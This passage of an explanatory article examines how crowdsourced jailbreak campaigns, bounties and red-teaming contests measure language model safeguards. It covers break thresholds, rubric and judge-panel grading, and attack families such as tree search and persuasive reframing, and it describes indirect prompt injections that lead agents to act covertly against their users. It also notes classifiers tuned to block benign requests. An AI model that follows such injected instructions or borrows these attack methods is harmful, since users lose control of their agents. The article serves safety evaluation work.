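# How well language model safeguards hold up under long crowdsourced jailbreak campaigns

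## What a crowdsourced jailbreak campaign tests

In a crowdsourced jailbreak campaign, a developer or an independent tester invites many outsiders to make a language model produce output that its developer has tried to prevent. Language models are the systems that generate text in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The outsiders act as red-teamers, people who attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses. They work for prizes, a fee or enjoyment, over days or months, while the organiser logs what they tried and what succeeded. Developers now cite these logs when they release a model whose knowledge of biology or computer security could help someone do serious harm. How much a log with no successful jailbreaks shows about a model's safeguards depends on what people attacked, what the organiser paid them to find, and how hard they tried.

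### Safeguards and their layers

Safeguards are everything a developer uses to stop misuse of a model. Refusal training adjusts the model itself so that it declines harmful requests. Classifiers are separate, usually smaller AI systems that screen prompts or answers and block those they classify as harmful. In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) sort defences into five groups by where they act: a filter on the prompt, safety instructions that the developer puts before the conversation, training of the model itself, intervention while the model is generating its answer, and a filter on the finished answer.

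All five work on what passes between user and model. A company that runs a model as a service can also limit who gets access, review traffic afterwards and close accounts. Anthropic lists access controls and offline monitoring alongside classifiers and safety training for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026.

The case for stacking layers is that one can catch what another misses. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, compares this to designing an aircraft to land safely after one engine fails. A single layer can make a large difference. In Anthropic's test of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, adding classifiers to Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, according to its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). But classifiers can miss harmful requests, and they can also block harmless ones, which is called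 over-refusal. With Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block some requests that it knew were probably benign. This "safety margin" reduces misses but increases over-refusal.

A campaign rarely tests the whole defence at once, so its results usually apply to only part of it. For example, an organiser may suspend account bans so that red-teamers can keep going, or freeze the classifiers so that everyone attacks the same target.

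### One bad answer and a universal jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards and obtains output they should have stopped. In Xu and colleagues' formal definition, an attacker starts with a harmful request P that the model M would normally refuse and applies a transformation T to get a disguised prompt, P′ = T(P). The model returns a response, R = M(P′). The jailbreak succeeds if Judge(R, P), a yes-or-no verdict on whether the response fulfils the intent of the request, is true. The verdict uses the original P because the disguise may have changed the wording beyond recognition. A shocking answer therefore doesn't count if it would be no use to someone who wanted what P asked for.

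That formula covers one request, and dangerous projects usually take many. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the work of the UK government's AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) distinguishes a one-off toxic reply from a method that keeps yielding accurate, harmful information across a long series of questions. Such a method is a universal jailbreak, a single reusable strategy that works on most or all harmful requests in a domain. The threshold for "most" depends on the test.

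Suppose a project needs thirty answers, and each requires a different jailbreak that takes two hours to find. The attacker would need sixty hours, and every blocked attempt would leave a trace that the developer's monitoring might detect. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker only has to search once and can share the result with people who could never have found it themselves.

Narrow jailbreaks can still be serious. In its draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks, Anthropic scores breadth separately, partly because when causing harm takes several steps, a broader technique is more likely to cover all of them. But reviewers can also raise the rating for a single output that is dangerous by itself, such as one that identifies a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software. The argument for concentrating on universal jailbreaks is strongest when causing harm requires a long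 project, as with biological weapons.

It also explains why impressions of the same model differ so much. Davies's team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on a narrow set of biological misuse requests and about ten minutes on other harmful topics. A screenshot of a jailbreak posted on release day may be genuine but provide almost no evidence about the domain that the developer spent its money defending.

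### Why developers invite a crowd

Developers test their models with their own staff and hired professionals. Gray Swan (2024), a security company that runs public contests, says this testing is useful but argues that nobody can use it to predict what will happen after a model's public release. A contest simulates that release under controlled conditions.

A crowd adds variety, among other things. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. A recruiter would probably not have found that person. Automated attacks have not fully replaced people either. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes them as slow, expensive and routinely worse than skilled people. One well-known method sends 512 queries in each of 500 rounds, 256,000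 in all, to tune one short string of text. In the paper's own online competition, which drew more than 500 participants, people succeeded in every scenario, including those where a fixed set of attacks had failed completely.

Prize money also attracts people with the right skills and gives them a reason to report a jailbreak to the developer instead of publishing it. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* lists providing a central, legitimate channel for reports among its aims. The prize rules affect which jailbreaks get reported. If only universal jailbreaks earn prizes, red-teamers have little reason to write up narrow ones, so a low count of narrow ones is weak evidence that few exist.

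The two main formats are open contests and bounties. An open contest is a public competition in which many people attack several models for prizes, so the models can be compared. A bounty is a standing or time-limited offer of money for a defined kind of break in one system, which concentrates the effort. Bounties are often private. Anthropic and OpenAI both select applicants and have them sign non-disclosure agreements, so outsiders learn what happened mostly from the company whose system was attacked.

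A crowd's ability to test a model can change over time, however. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the pool of people able and willing to attack leading models has shrunk as the work has become more technical. The company's online community still has about 15,000 members, but Fredrikson said it would be shrinking without considerable effort to keep people engaged. A model that withstands attacks in a 2026 contest may have faced fewer capable attackers than a weaker model did in 2024, and membership figures alone would not show the difference.

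### Four meanings of "robust"

Developers and testers apply the word "robust" to at least four properties, and a system can have one without the others.

Resistance to a fixed list of known attacks is the easiest kind to measure. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from papers, code repositories and forums. They combined these into 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided attacks, which they ran against four leading models in July 2026. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Among the random attacks alone, 63 were universal against xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every attack was static, meaning that it did not change in response to what the target did.

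Such a test treats all models alike and is easy to repeat, but it is better at showing that a model's safeguards are weak than at showing that they are strong. FAR.AI presents it as a minimum standard, and its public summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), warns that passing does not certify that a model is safe. Lists of prompts also become outdated because developers patch those that circulate widely, which is why Timm and colleagues adapted public techniques instead of copying them. Gray Swan, whose contests supply attacks for its benchmarks, keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

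An adaptive attacker, who studies a defence, alters the attack to counter it and puts substantial resources into the search, is harder to stop than a fixed list of attacks. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences this way and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12. For two defences that relied on carefully arranged prompts, the success rate was as little as 1% with standard attacks and above 95% with adaptive ones. Some of the 12 guard against prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in material that the model reads, and the team attacked each defence in isolation. The percentages therefore do not carry over to a commercial service with several layers and account bans, but they are a good reason to distrust any claim of robustness that rests only on a fixed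 list.

*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (Franco, 2026) found a similar split between static and adaptive attacks on two commercial models. The study used automated attacks with 7,826 harmful requests, and three judge models voted on each apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. Static disguises had almost stopped working, and most of the remaining breaks came from attacks that adjusted themselves over repeated tries.

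Endurance is how long a system holds while capable people keep attacking it. Davies compares two models released six months apart. Davies's team took about ten minutes to jailbreak the earlier one, using an attack that was already public, and more than seven hours to jailbreak the later one. That is a roughly fortyfold gain, but the team had still broken every model it had tried. Davies calls hours "a pretty rough metric". Calendar time is rougher, since a month in which nobody competent tried is no evidence of endurance. The team has also built more sophisticated attacks each time defenders have made progress, so the seven hours in 2025 measures the defence only against the attackers of that year.

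A long campaign can also test how quickly a developer repairs a safeguard. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. Fast repair requires someone to notice the break, so it depends on monitoring and reporting channels, which a test of prompts and answers doesn't cover. The speed of repair can matter more than how long a safeguard holds before it breaks. If a system breaks every three weeks and its developer fixes it within a day, it is vulnerable for about 17 days a year, compared with about 90 days for a system that breaks once and stays broken for three months.

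Durability is a question about adaptive attackers, endurance and repair. A good score on a fixed list is at most a condition of entry.

### From public contests to standing bounties

The early public contests were closer to games. In 2023, Schulhoff and colleagues ran the HackAPrompt competition, and Toyer and colleagues ran the online game Tensor Trust. Nasr and colleagues cite both as cases where people outperformed automated attacks. In LMSYS's *RedTeam Arena* (2024), thousands of players tried to get models to say forbidden words. Gray Swan's first championship, in September and October 2024, was more ambitious. Its 631 participants made about 100,000 attempts on 25 models for $40,000 in prizes. Fredrikson told Kahn that the weakest models were jailbroken within minutes and even the best-defended ones usually within about a day.

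Alongside open contests, companies have offered bounties for jailbreaking single systems. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a defence it had not yet released. In February 2025 the company reported that two months of invited attacks had produced none. It then opened a week-long public demo, during which one participant found a universal jailbreak. OpenAI set bounties on ChatGPT agent in July 2025, on GPT-5 that September and on GPT-5.5 in April 2026. In July 2026 it turned the series into an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Open contests have meanwhile shifted to agents, which are models that browse and act on a user's behalf. For example, Gray Swan's October 2026 competition offered $300,000 in prizes and was sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the AI company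 Reflection AI.

### What a campaign has to settle

Fable 5 was released with a typical result from a public jailbreak bounty. SC World, citing Anthropic's documentation, reported that about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak and two that worked only on particular tasks. Interpreting this result requires answering several questions in order, because each answer depends on the ones before it.

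The result of a crowdsourced jailbreak campaign depends on what counts as a break. "No universal jailbreak" means that no attack met a particular threshold, and a looser threshold might have given a different count. The result also depends on who attacked and how hard they tried. The figures work out at one attempt every 36 seconds, which leaves little time for thought about most of them. The unit matters too, because two systems can change places depending on whether the organiser measures resistance in attempts, hours or dollars. A defence can also affect legitimate users. Fable 5 launched with a much larger safety margin than any earlier Anthropic model, so some of its resistance came from blocking harmless requests.

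The last question is what it means when no one reports a universal jailbreak. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The US government restricted it on June 12 over a cybersecurity jailbreak, and users worldwide regained access on July 1, after a fix, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

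## Defining a break and grading the answers

The organiser of a campaign should decide which answers count as breaks before the first attempt, because red-teamers work towards whatever earns the prize. In its first bounty, Anthropic paid for an answer once it contained half the detail of an answer from an undefended model, which was trained to be helpful but not to refuse. No report reached full detail on more than five of the ten target questions. But Anthropic had not offered extra money for full detail, and it concedes that better incentives might have produced stronger attacks. An organiser who raises the threshold afterwards can't tell from the log whether red-teamers were unable to get fuller answers or just had no incentive to.

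The organiser also has to decide how to count repeated attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, criticise a published result in which one attack succeeded on 89% of requests and a rival on 31%. The researchers who published it had drawn one answer per request from the rival attack. From their own they had drawn 392, picked the most promising, and counted the request as broken if that answer succeeded. If one try succeeds with probability p, at least one of K tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. An attack that succeeds on 1% of single tries can therefore score 98% when it gets 392 tries per request.

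Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 plain requests, without any jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model that had been among the safest in a comparison of 17 jailbreak methods. They tried each request fifty times with the model's randomness turned up, and 83% of the requests counted as breaks. The best method in the original comparison had scored 88%, though under a different judge. Such mismatches are usually impossible to correct later unless the organiser has kept very detailed logs.

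The list of forbidden requests needs the same care. One of those 160 asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which doesn't violate a provider's rules on any reasonable reading. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests meant to breach OpenAI's policy on political activities and judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two harmless.

For their July 2026 test, Timm and colleagues wrote 180 technical requests across five domains and had two specialists rate each one for feasibility, harm, and whether someone could reword it innocently. The last rating matters because an attacker can leave out the motive if the request stops being harmful without it. The team also added 180 blunter requests, for a total of 72 per domain.

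### Four thresholds and one attack log

Testers use at least four thresholds for a break. The loosest is a single harmful answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the 2026 follow-up to its first classifier paper, Anthropic looks for a strategy that gets the model to answer all eight target questions with at least half the detail an undefended model would give. It also counts "high-risk vulnerabilities", which are attacks that get more than five of the eight answered at that level. Timm and colleagues call an attack universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in a domain.

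The choice matters a lot, as an invented example illustrates. A red-teamer makes 400 attempts at eight forbidden questions, and the safeguards block 384 of the attempts. The remaining 16 come from two finished strategies, A and B, each tried once on every question. The scores below are percentages of the average score of an undefended model's answers.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
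|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | 92 | 81 | 77 | 66 | 58 | 54 | 41 | 20 |
| Strategy B | 15 | 30 | 10 | 22 | 35 | 12 | 63 | 57 |

Taking half detail as the standard for a harmful answer, the verdicts are:

| Definition of a break | What the log contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Any one harmful answer | Eight answers at half detail or better | Broken |
| More than five of eight questions | A answers six | Broken |
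| More than three quarters of requests | A answers exactly three quarters | Not broken |
| All eight questions, one strategy | A answers six, B answers two | Not broken |
| All eight questions, strategies combined | A and B together cover all eight | Broken |

The attack success rate is 2% (8 out of 400) if the organiser counts attempts, but 100% if the organiser counts questions with at least one successful attempt. If the required detail rises to 75%, strategy A gets answers to three questions and no longer counts as a high-risk vulnerability. All of these results are true of the log, so a developer who had not committed to a definition could publish whichever it liked.

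Real campaigns produce the same split. In one test of a later classifier system, Anthropic counted five high-risk vulnerabilities but found no attack that got the model to answer all eight questions.

The case for a demanding threshold assumes an attacker without scientific training, the kind Anthropic worries about most. Such people can't check an answer for themselves and need help at nearly every step. In the first paper, Anthropic models a harmful project as a chain of independent steps and gives the attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each, in line with its most successful red-teamer. The chance of getting detailed answers at every step of a ten-step project is then 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Anthropic presents the model only as an illustration, and it favors the defender by assuming that the attacker needs help at every step. A trained attacker may need help with just two, and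 a strategy that answers six questions out of eight could be enough for that person. The high-risk category is useful because it includes attacks of this kind, which a count of universal jailbreaks leaves out.

A rule that requires answers to every question also depends heavily on the hardest one. In the first bounty, only four reports got past the safeguards on the hardest question, while more than thirty did on the easiest. An organiser could make almost any system look unbreakable by adding one question that hardly anyone can get it to answer. Anthropic recommends choosing questions that a malicious actor would need answered, which is sensible, but outsiders can't check the choice when the questions are secret.

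### Rubric grading, step by step

"Half the detail" needs a measurement. Rubric grading scores an answer against a list of the details that a harmful answer would need to contain. Anthropic's version works as follows:

1. The organiser puts the forbidden question to an undefended model and collects several answers. Anthropic uses five.
2. A language model lists the key facts in each answer, grouped by topic, and merges the lists into one rubric. It skips words that already appear in the question, along with most general knowledge and safety advice, so that a refusal or a vague reply earns nothing.
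3. The organiser counts how many of the rubric's topics the undefended answers cover on average. This is the reference score.
4. If the candidate answer is in code or another language, a model first turns it into plain English. A grading model then marks each topic as present or absent.
5. The organiser compares the candidate's total with a set fraction of the reference score.

Suppose the forbidden question were how to bake a sourdough loaf. The merged rubric might have twelve topics, such as the ratio of flour to water, the rising time and the oven temperature. No single answer from an undefended model covers all twelve. Anthropic finds that most cover about two thirds, so the reference score would be eight topics. An answer in the bounty had to reach half of that, or four topics. For its automated tests, Anthropic lowered the threshold to a quarter, with a minimum of two topics, so two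 topics would be enough.

Timm and colleagues also use a threshold of one half, but they apply it to all the harmful details in the rubric. With the same twelve topics, an answer would need six. An answer covering four therefore counts as a break under Anthropic's bounty rule but not under Timm and colleagues' rule. Their graders must also score the answer at least 0.75 out of 1 for both compliance and relevance.

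Red-teamers soon found that the rubric rewarded padding. Anthropic had told its grading model to credit a key fact wherever it appeared, even inside irrelevant text, because attackers hide answers that way. Many of the highest-scoring reports in the first bounty came from asking about a harmless related subject and getting very long replies, which earned points through volume. Anthropic's staff found that many such replies mentioned the right things without enough context for anyone to act on them.

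If the forbidden question were the sourdough question, this would be like asking for everything about grain processing and scoring points whenever a temperature or resting time happened to match. Anthropic concluded that the red-teamers had mostly exploited weaknesses in the evaluation rather than defeated the classifiers.

In the automated tests, a second model looks at the original question, the answer and the rubric marks, and decides whether the answer addresses the question. Anthropic reports that separating this decision from counting the rubric marks reduced the number of harmless answers marked as harmful. The bounty had no such step. Since such errors inflated the number of successes, they don't undermine Anthropic's finding that nobody got the model to answer all ten questions, but they make the count of partial successes hard to interpret.

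For later campaigns, Anthropic replaced four of its eight questions and gave red-teamers the old ones, with their rubrics, as practice. This showed them what a good answer looked like without revealing the rubrics for the new questions. Anthropic found that it improved the quality of submissions.

A rubric is also limited by the accuracy of the model that produced its reference answers. Timm and colleagues derived theirs from ten answers that a jailbroken open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave to each request. If the reference answers share a mistake, a candidate answer earns a point for repeating it and loses one for getting it right.

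### Checks, experts and judge panels

When the target is an agent, the organiser can often check what it did instead of grading what it wrote. A tester might give an agent a fake customer database, forbid it to send records outside the company, and search the outgoing mail for a planted name. This check is easy to run and gives the same result every time, but it works only for actions the organiser anticipated. An agent that leaks the record another way passes, and so does one that tries to send it but fails because it mistypes the address. Programmatic checks are of little use for grading dangerous explanations, because searching for a planted name can't show whether a procedure would work.

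Human experts can judge an explanation, but they are slow and they disagree. To test their automated graders, Timm and colleagues had experienced red-teamers label 600 answers by hand. Two people independently labelled a fifth of the answers, and their agreement was good for this kind of work, at 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

However, the labellers were not specialists in weapons or computer security. For technical requests, they judged whether an answer was specific and consistent enough for a specialist to check, but not whether it was correct. Specialists had reviewed the technical requests earlier and partly disagreed about which chemistry and explosives requests were feasible and harmful, since much of that material also has ordinary industrial uses.

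Many testers now use language models as judges. One way to combine judges is to give each a different task. Timm and colleagues run the same small model, GPT-5.4-mini, as three separate judges for compliance, relevance and rubric coverage, and an answer has to pass all three. This catches answers that comply but are off topic, as well as relevant answers that lack substance. It offers less protection against a blind spot in GPT-5.4-mini, because all three judges would share it. The alternative is to ask several models from different companies the same question and take a vote.

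### The red-team study of Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

The largest recent example of such a vote is *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a revised version of the automated study first published in June 2026. It adds Fable 5.1 to the two models in the original. The 7,826 harmful intents fall into ten categories and 55 subcategories, from fraud and malware to medical advice and copyright. An uncensored open-weight model served as the attacker and used four families of attack: tree search over many candidate prompts, repeated rewriting after refusals, persuasive reframing in a single step, and fixed disguises.

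During an attack, a fast scoring model flagged apparent successes. Five judge models, each from a different vendor, then assessed each flagged answer, and Franco counted it as a jailbreak only if at least four of the five rated it harmful. The panel confirmed 1,315 harmful completions from Opus 4.8, 620 from Fable 5 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1.

These totals are not comparable as they stand. Fable 5.1 faced only tree search and persuasion, while the other two models faced all four families, and the rewriting campaigns against them covered different numbers of subcategories. Restricting the comparison to tree search and persuasion gives 15,652 attempts per model on identical intents:

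| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful according to at least 1 of 5 judges | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 of 5 (the study's rule) | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |
| Attempts that drew any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |

Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule. Opus 4.8 has the highest if one or two votes are enough, and Fable 5.1 has the highest if three or more are required. Franco could make this comparison because the study kept every judge's individual verdict, a simple precaution that other organisers could copy.

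The judges differed greatly in strictness. GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5% of the flagged answers harmful and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 20.0%, so requiring a unanimous vote leaves most of the decision to Gemini. In the earlier version, one of the three judges confirmed 99 to 100% of the cases it reviewed, so the outcome effectively depended on a single vote. The number of judges is a poor measure of a panel's quality unless the organiser also reports how each one voted.

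The three models differed most under persuasion, which succeeded on 3.00% of attempts against Opus 4.8, 0.42% against Fable 5 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1. With tree search, the rates were 8.52%, 5.02% and 8.75%. Fable 5's rate was lower partly because it returned nothing to nearly half of the attempts, and an empty reply can't be harmful. Among attempts that drew a reply, tree search succeeded 10.1% of the time against Opus 4.8, 9.7% against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1. Empty replies protect against misuse, but legitimate users may also get them, and a success rate computed over all attempts doesn't reflect that.

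The averages also don't show the large differences between subjects. Fable 5.1 broke on 45.6% of attempts about psychological manipulation, Opus 4.8 on 26.7% of those about phishing and ransomware, and Fable 5 on 21.7% of those about misinformation.

Franco interprets the results as evidence that robustness can decline from one version to the next. The evidence for a decline under persuasion is fairly strong because the gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is so wide. The exact size of the decline is less certain because Franco used a different attacker model when testing Fable 5.1 some months later. The study also tested the models through a hosted interface and did not reproduce the monitoring and filters of a full commercial service.

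These 620 completions from Fable 5 don't contradict Timm and colleagues, who found no universal jailbreak for the same model. Franco uses a definition close to the loosest of the four thresholds and applies it to a very wide range of subjects. A model can give hundreds of isolated harmful answers about misinformation and market manipulation even if no single attack reliably extracts its knowledge of biology.

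### False breaks and missed breaks

Even a very accurate grader makes many mistakes when it grades enough answers. If a campaign produces 300,000 harmless answers and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of them, there will be 300 false breaks. If the log also contains 30 real breaks and the grader catches them all, only 30 of the 330 flagged answers, about 9%, are real breaks. This proportion falls as safeguards improve, because real breaks become rarer while the number of harmless answers wrongly flagged stays about the same.

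This error is manageable if people read the answers the grader flags. At ten minutes each, 330 answers take 55 hours. Reviewers have to read each answer to the end, however, because reading only the first lines would lead them to overturn some correct verdicts. In a small sample of answers that all five judges had called harmful, Franco found that roughly a fifth opened with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing. Most of these then supplied what the attacker had asked for.

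Requiring success on many requests also protects against grading errors. The three graders used by Timm and colleagues wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless answers, measured against the adjudicated human labels. At that rate, 300,000 harmless answers would produce 6,900 false breaks. But an attack counts as universal only if it passes on at least 55 of a domain's 72 requests, and scattered errors at that rate would almost never produce that many passes.

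Missed breaks are harder to deal with, and a high threshold for calling an attack universal makes their effect worse. The same graders missed 23.6% of the answers that people had labelled as real jailbreaks. If those misses fell evenly across attacks, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would be expected to score 0.764 × 90% plus 0.023 × 10%, or about 69%, which is too low to count as universal. In biology the graders missed 33% of real jailbreaks, so even an attack that worked on every request would average 67%.

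The real situation is probably better than this. Graders are more likely to miss vague, borderline answers than the full answers a strong attack produces, and Timm and colleagues recorded ten universal jailbreaks in biology against Grok 4.3, an earlier xAI model. But their validation sample contained no answers from Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and the predecessors of these models that it did include had rarely broken in preliminary runs. The miss rate is therefore least certain for the models with the best results.

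Franco's panel can't recover missed breaks either, because the judges only saw what the fast scorer had flagged, so the study treats its rates as lower bounds. In the tree search campaign against Fable 5.1, the attacker model did the initial scoring itself, and the panel confirmed 93.8% of its flags. In the other campaigns with reported figures, the panel confirmed between 15.5% and 71.8%. The higher rate may mean that the attacker model was too cautious in flagging answers and missed more real breaks.

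To estimate how many breaks the grader missed, people need to read a large random sample of the answers it passed as harmless. If they read 3,000 and find no breaks, the rate of missed breaks could still be as high as about 0.1% at 95% confidence, or 300 in 300,000 answers.

Both errors enter into a formula that Chouldechova and colleagues give for the rate an organiser should expect to report:

reported rate = (share of real breaks caught × true rate) + (share of harmless answers wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

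A grader can bias a comparison of two models even if it is equally accurate on both. In one example, half of each model's answers are real breaks, and the grader is right about 80% of each model's answers. On the first model, it catches 90% of real breaks and wrongly flags 30% of harmless answers, for a reported break rate of 60%. On the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, for a reported rate of 46%, so the grader's errors alone create a 14-point gap.

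This can happen in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two graders often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe habits for compliance, a mistake they rarely made with other models. The formula shows that using the same five judges throughout doesn't guarantee that the gaps between models stay intact, contrary to Franco's argument, because a judge may be stricter with one model's style of answering than with another's. Fable 5 consistently ranks first, which makes a large distortion there less likely. Only human labels for each model separately would settle whether the gaps are distorted, and Franco's study has no large-scale audit of that kind.

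### When a jailbroken answer is useless

All of these graders mainly measure whether the model complied. But the person asking also needs a correct answer, and jailbroken answers are often wrong. A prompt strange enough to get past the safeguards may also confuse the model, or force it to answer in a form that leaves little room for careful reasoning.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and Bowen, 2024) drew the field's attention to this problem at a time when papers often reported jailbreak success rates near 100%. It introduced a set of forbidden prompts that call for specific information and an automated grader that scores how useful the replies are. Existing graders had greatly overstated success compared with human judgments, partly because jailbreaks that got past a model's safety training also tended to make the model less capable.

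That loss is difficult to measure directly, because few people are qualified to grade a weapons recipe and testing one would be dangerous. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics and biology, then jailbroke the models and checked their answers. They tried eight jailbreaks on five benchmarks and called the resulting loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax. Every jailbreak got past the refusals in mathematics, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%. The method assumes that jailbreaks reduce accuracy about as much on harmless questions as on harmful ones, which is plausible but hard to confirm.

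By 2026, researchers had moved from measuring how much a jailbreak damages a model to checking whether a particular harmful answer is correct. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) collected 154 answers that were deliberately wrong, though the models appeared to comply. Five existing grading methods accepted between 57% and 96% of them as successful jailbreaks. StrongREJECT's grader had the highest rate. It was designed to catch empty answers and cannot look up whether a detailed one is true.

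Wu and colleagues' method, SEAV, splits an answer into steps and checks each one against web sources. It then works out which steps depend on others, checks their order, and scores whether someone could follow the whole procedure. The researchers applied it to multi-step answers labelled as successful jailbreaks in four public datasets. SEAV rejected 22.1%, 34.7% and 51.0% of these answers in three of the datasets, and none in the fourth, which had higher-quality labels.

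Many published success rates therefore probably overstate how much usable help attackers obtained. The exact percentages should be read with caution because the samples held only 49 to 77 answers each, and when SEAV rejected an answer, no independent expert settled whether SEAV or the original label was right. SEAV also accepted 42% of the deliberately wrong answers, and it can pass instructions that are correct but too vague to carry out. On a set of 262 answers with human labels, it did about as well as StrongREJECT's much simpler grader. At roughly $200 per 1,000 answers, checking 300,000 would cost $60,000, so in a large campaign SEAV makes more sense as a second check on flagged answers.

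For some requests, a willing answer is a failure of the safeguard even if the answer is wrong. Wu and colleagues give sexual material involving children, threats against identifiable people and routes to weapons of mass destruction as cases where a model should refuse outright. An organiser can record both whether the model answered, which shows the developer where the safeguard needs repair, and whether the answer was correct, which shows what an attacker could have gained.

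Anthropic's measurements on Claude Opus 4 are a reason not to rely on the jailbreak tax to limit the harm from attacks that get through. Anthropic applied two attacks that had got past its older classifiers and tested the model on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model scored 74.2% without an attack, 32.3% under the first attack and 49% under the second. Each question has four options, so guessing would yield about 25%. The first attack therefore left about 15% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second left about 49%.

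The difference between the two scores worries defenders. If every jailbreak reduced the model's performance equally, this jailbreak tax would work like an extra safeguard that no attacker could avoid. Such a large difference between two attacks suggests that attackers can search for a third that reduces performance less, and Anthropic expects that they could probably find one. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has since supported that concern with the finding stated in its title.

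## Running an open contest across many models

An open contest exposes many models to the same adaptive attackers. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a blog post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes such contests as particularly useful for testing models that already resist known attacks.

Three contests hosted by Gray Swan differ widely in scale:

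| | Championship, 2024 | Agent challenge, 2025 | Injection contest, published March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 631 | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 25 | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | about 100,000 | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Average attempts per model | about 4,000 | about 82,000 | about 21,000 |
| Submissions for judging | about 10,000 | – | 67,634 |
| Successes | – | about 62,000 | 8,648 |
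| Success rate, lowest to highest model | – | 1.5% to 6.5% | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| Prize money | $40,000 | $171,800 | $40,000 |

In the championship, participants tried to get harmful text out of models whose names Gray Swan had hidden. The targets included extremist propaganda and instructions for violence, hacking and drug production. *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* (Zou and Hausenloy, 2025) reports that a model counted as jailbroken once a single participant had obtained every target behaviour from it. By that standard, 23 of the 25 models were jailbroken. The other two, cygnet-bulwark and cygnet-knox, were Gray Swan's own prototypes.

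Gray Swan was therefore testing its own systems, and Zou, who co-wrote this account of the result, co-founded the company. Hiding the names kept participants from favouring or targeting the host's models, but Gray Swan also ran the contest and knew how its own defences worked. The prototypes were heavily defended, partly with circuit breakers, which interrupt a model when its internal activity points towards harmful output. Heavy defences can also block harmless requests. The result covers one contest, with an average of only 4,000 attempts per model, and does not show how either prototype fared afterwards.

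The agent challenge ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute as main sponsor. In 44 scenarios, participants tried to make AI agents break their own rules. The agents had simulated tools; a medical clerk agent, for example, had access to patient records. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* that participants broke every model on every target behaviour. In Gray Swan's published results (2025), attacks succeeded least often against Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning (1.47%) and most often against Llama 3.3 70B (6.49%).

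The injection contest lasted three weeks and tested indirect prompt injection, for example with a marketing email containing instructions to mark an urgent message as read. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) counted an attack as a success only if it met all the criteria for its scenario. Usually the agent had to carry out the harmful action without giving the user any hint of it. All 13 models failed at least once. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

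The contest tested injections, in which the user is the victim, so its success rates are little evidence of how well a model would withstand a jailbreak by a user seeking help with a weapon. It is still useful here because Dziemian and colleagues recorded in detail how a crowd behaves over several weeks. Participants could not see which model they were attacking, which matters because Anthropic proposed the contest and advised on its design, and one of its models came first.

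### Steering the crowd

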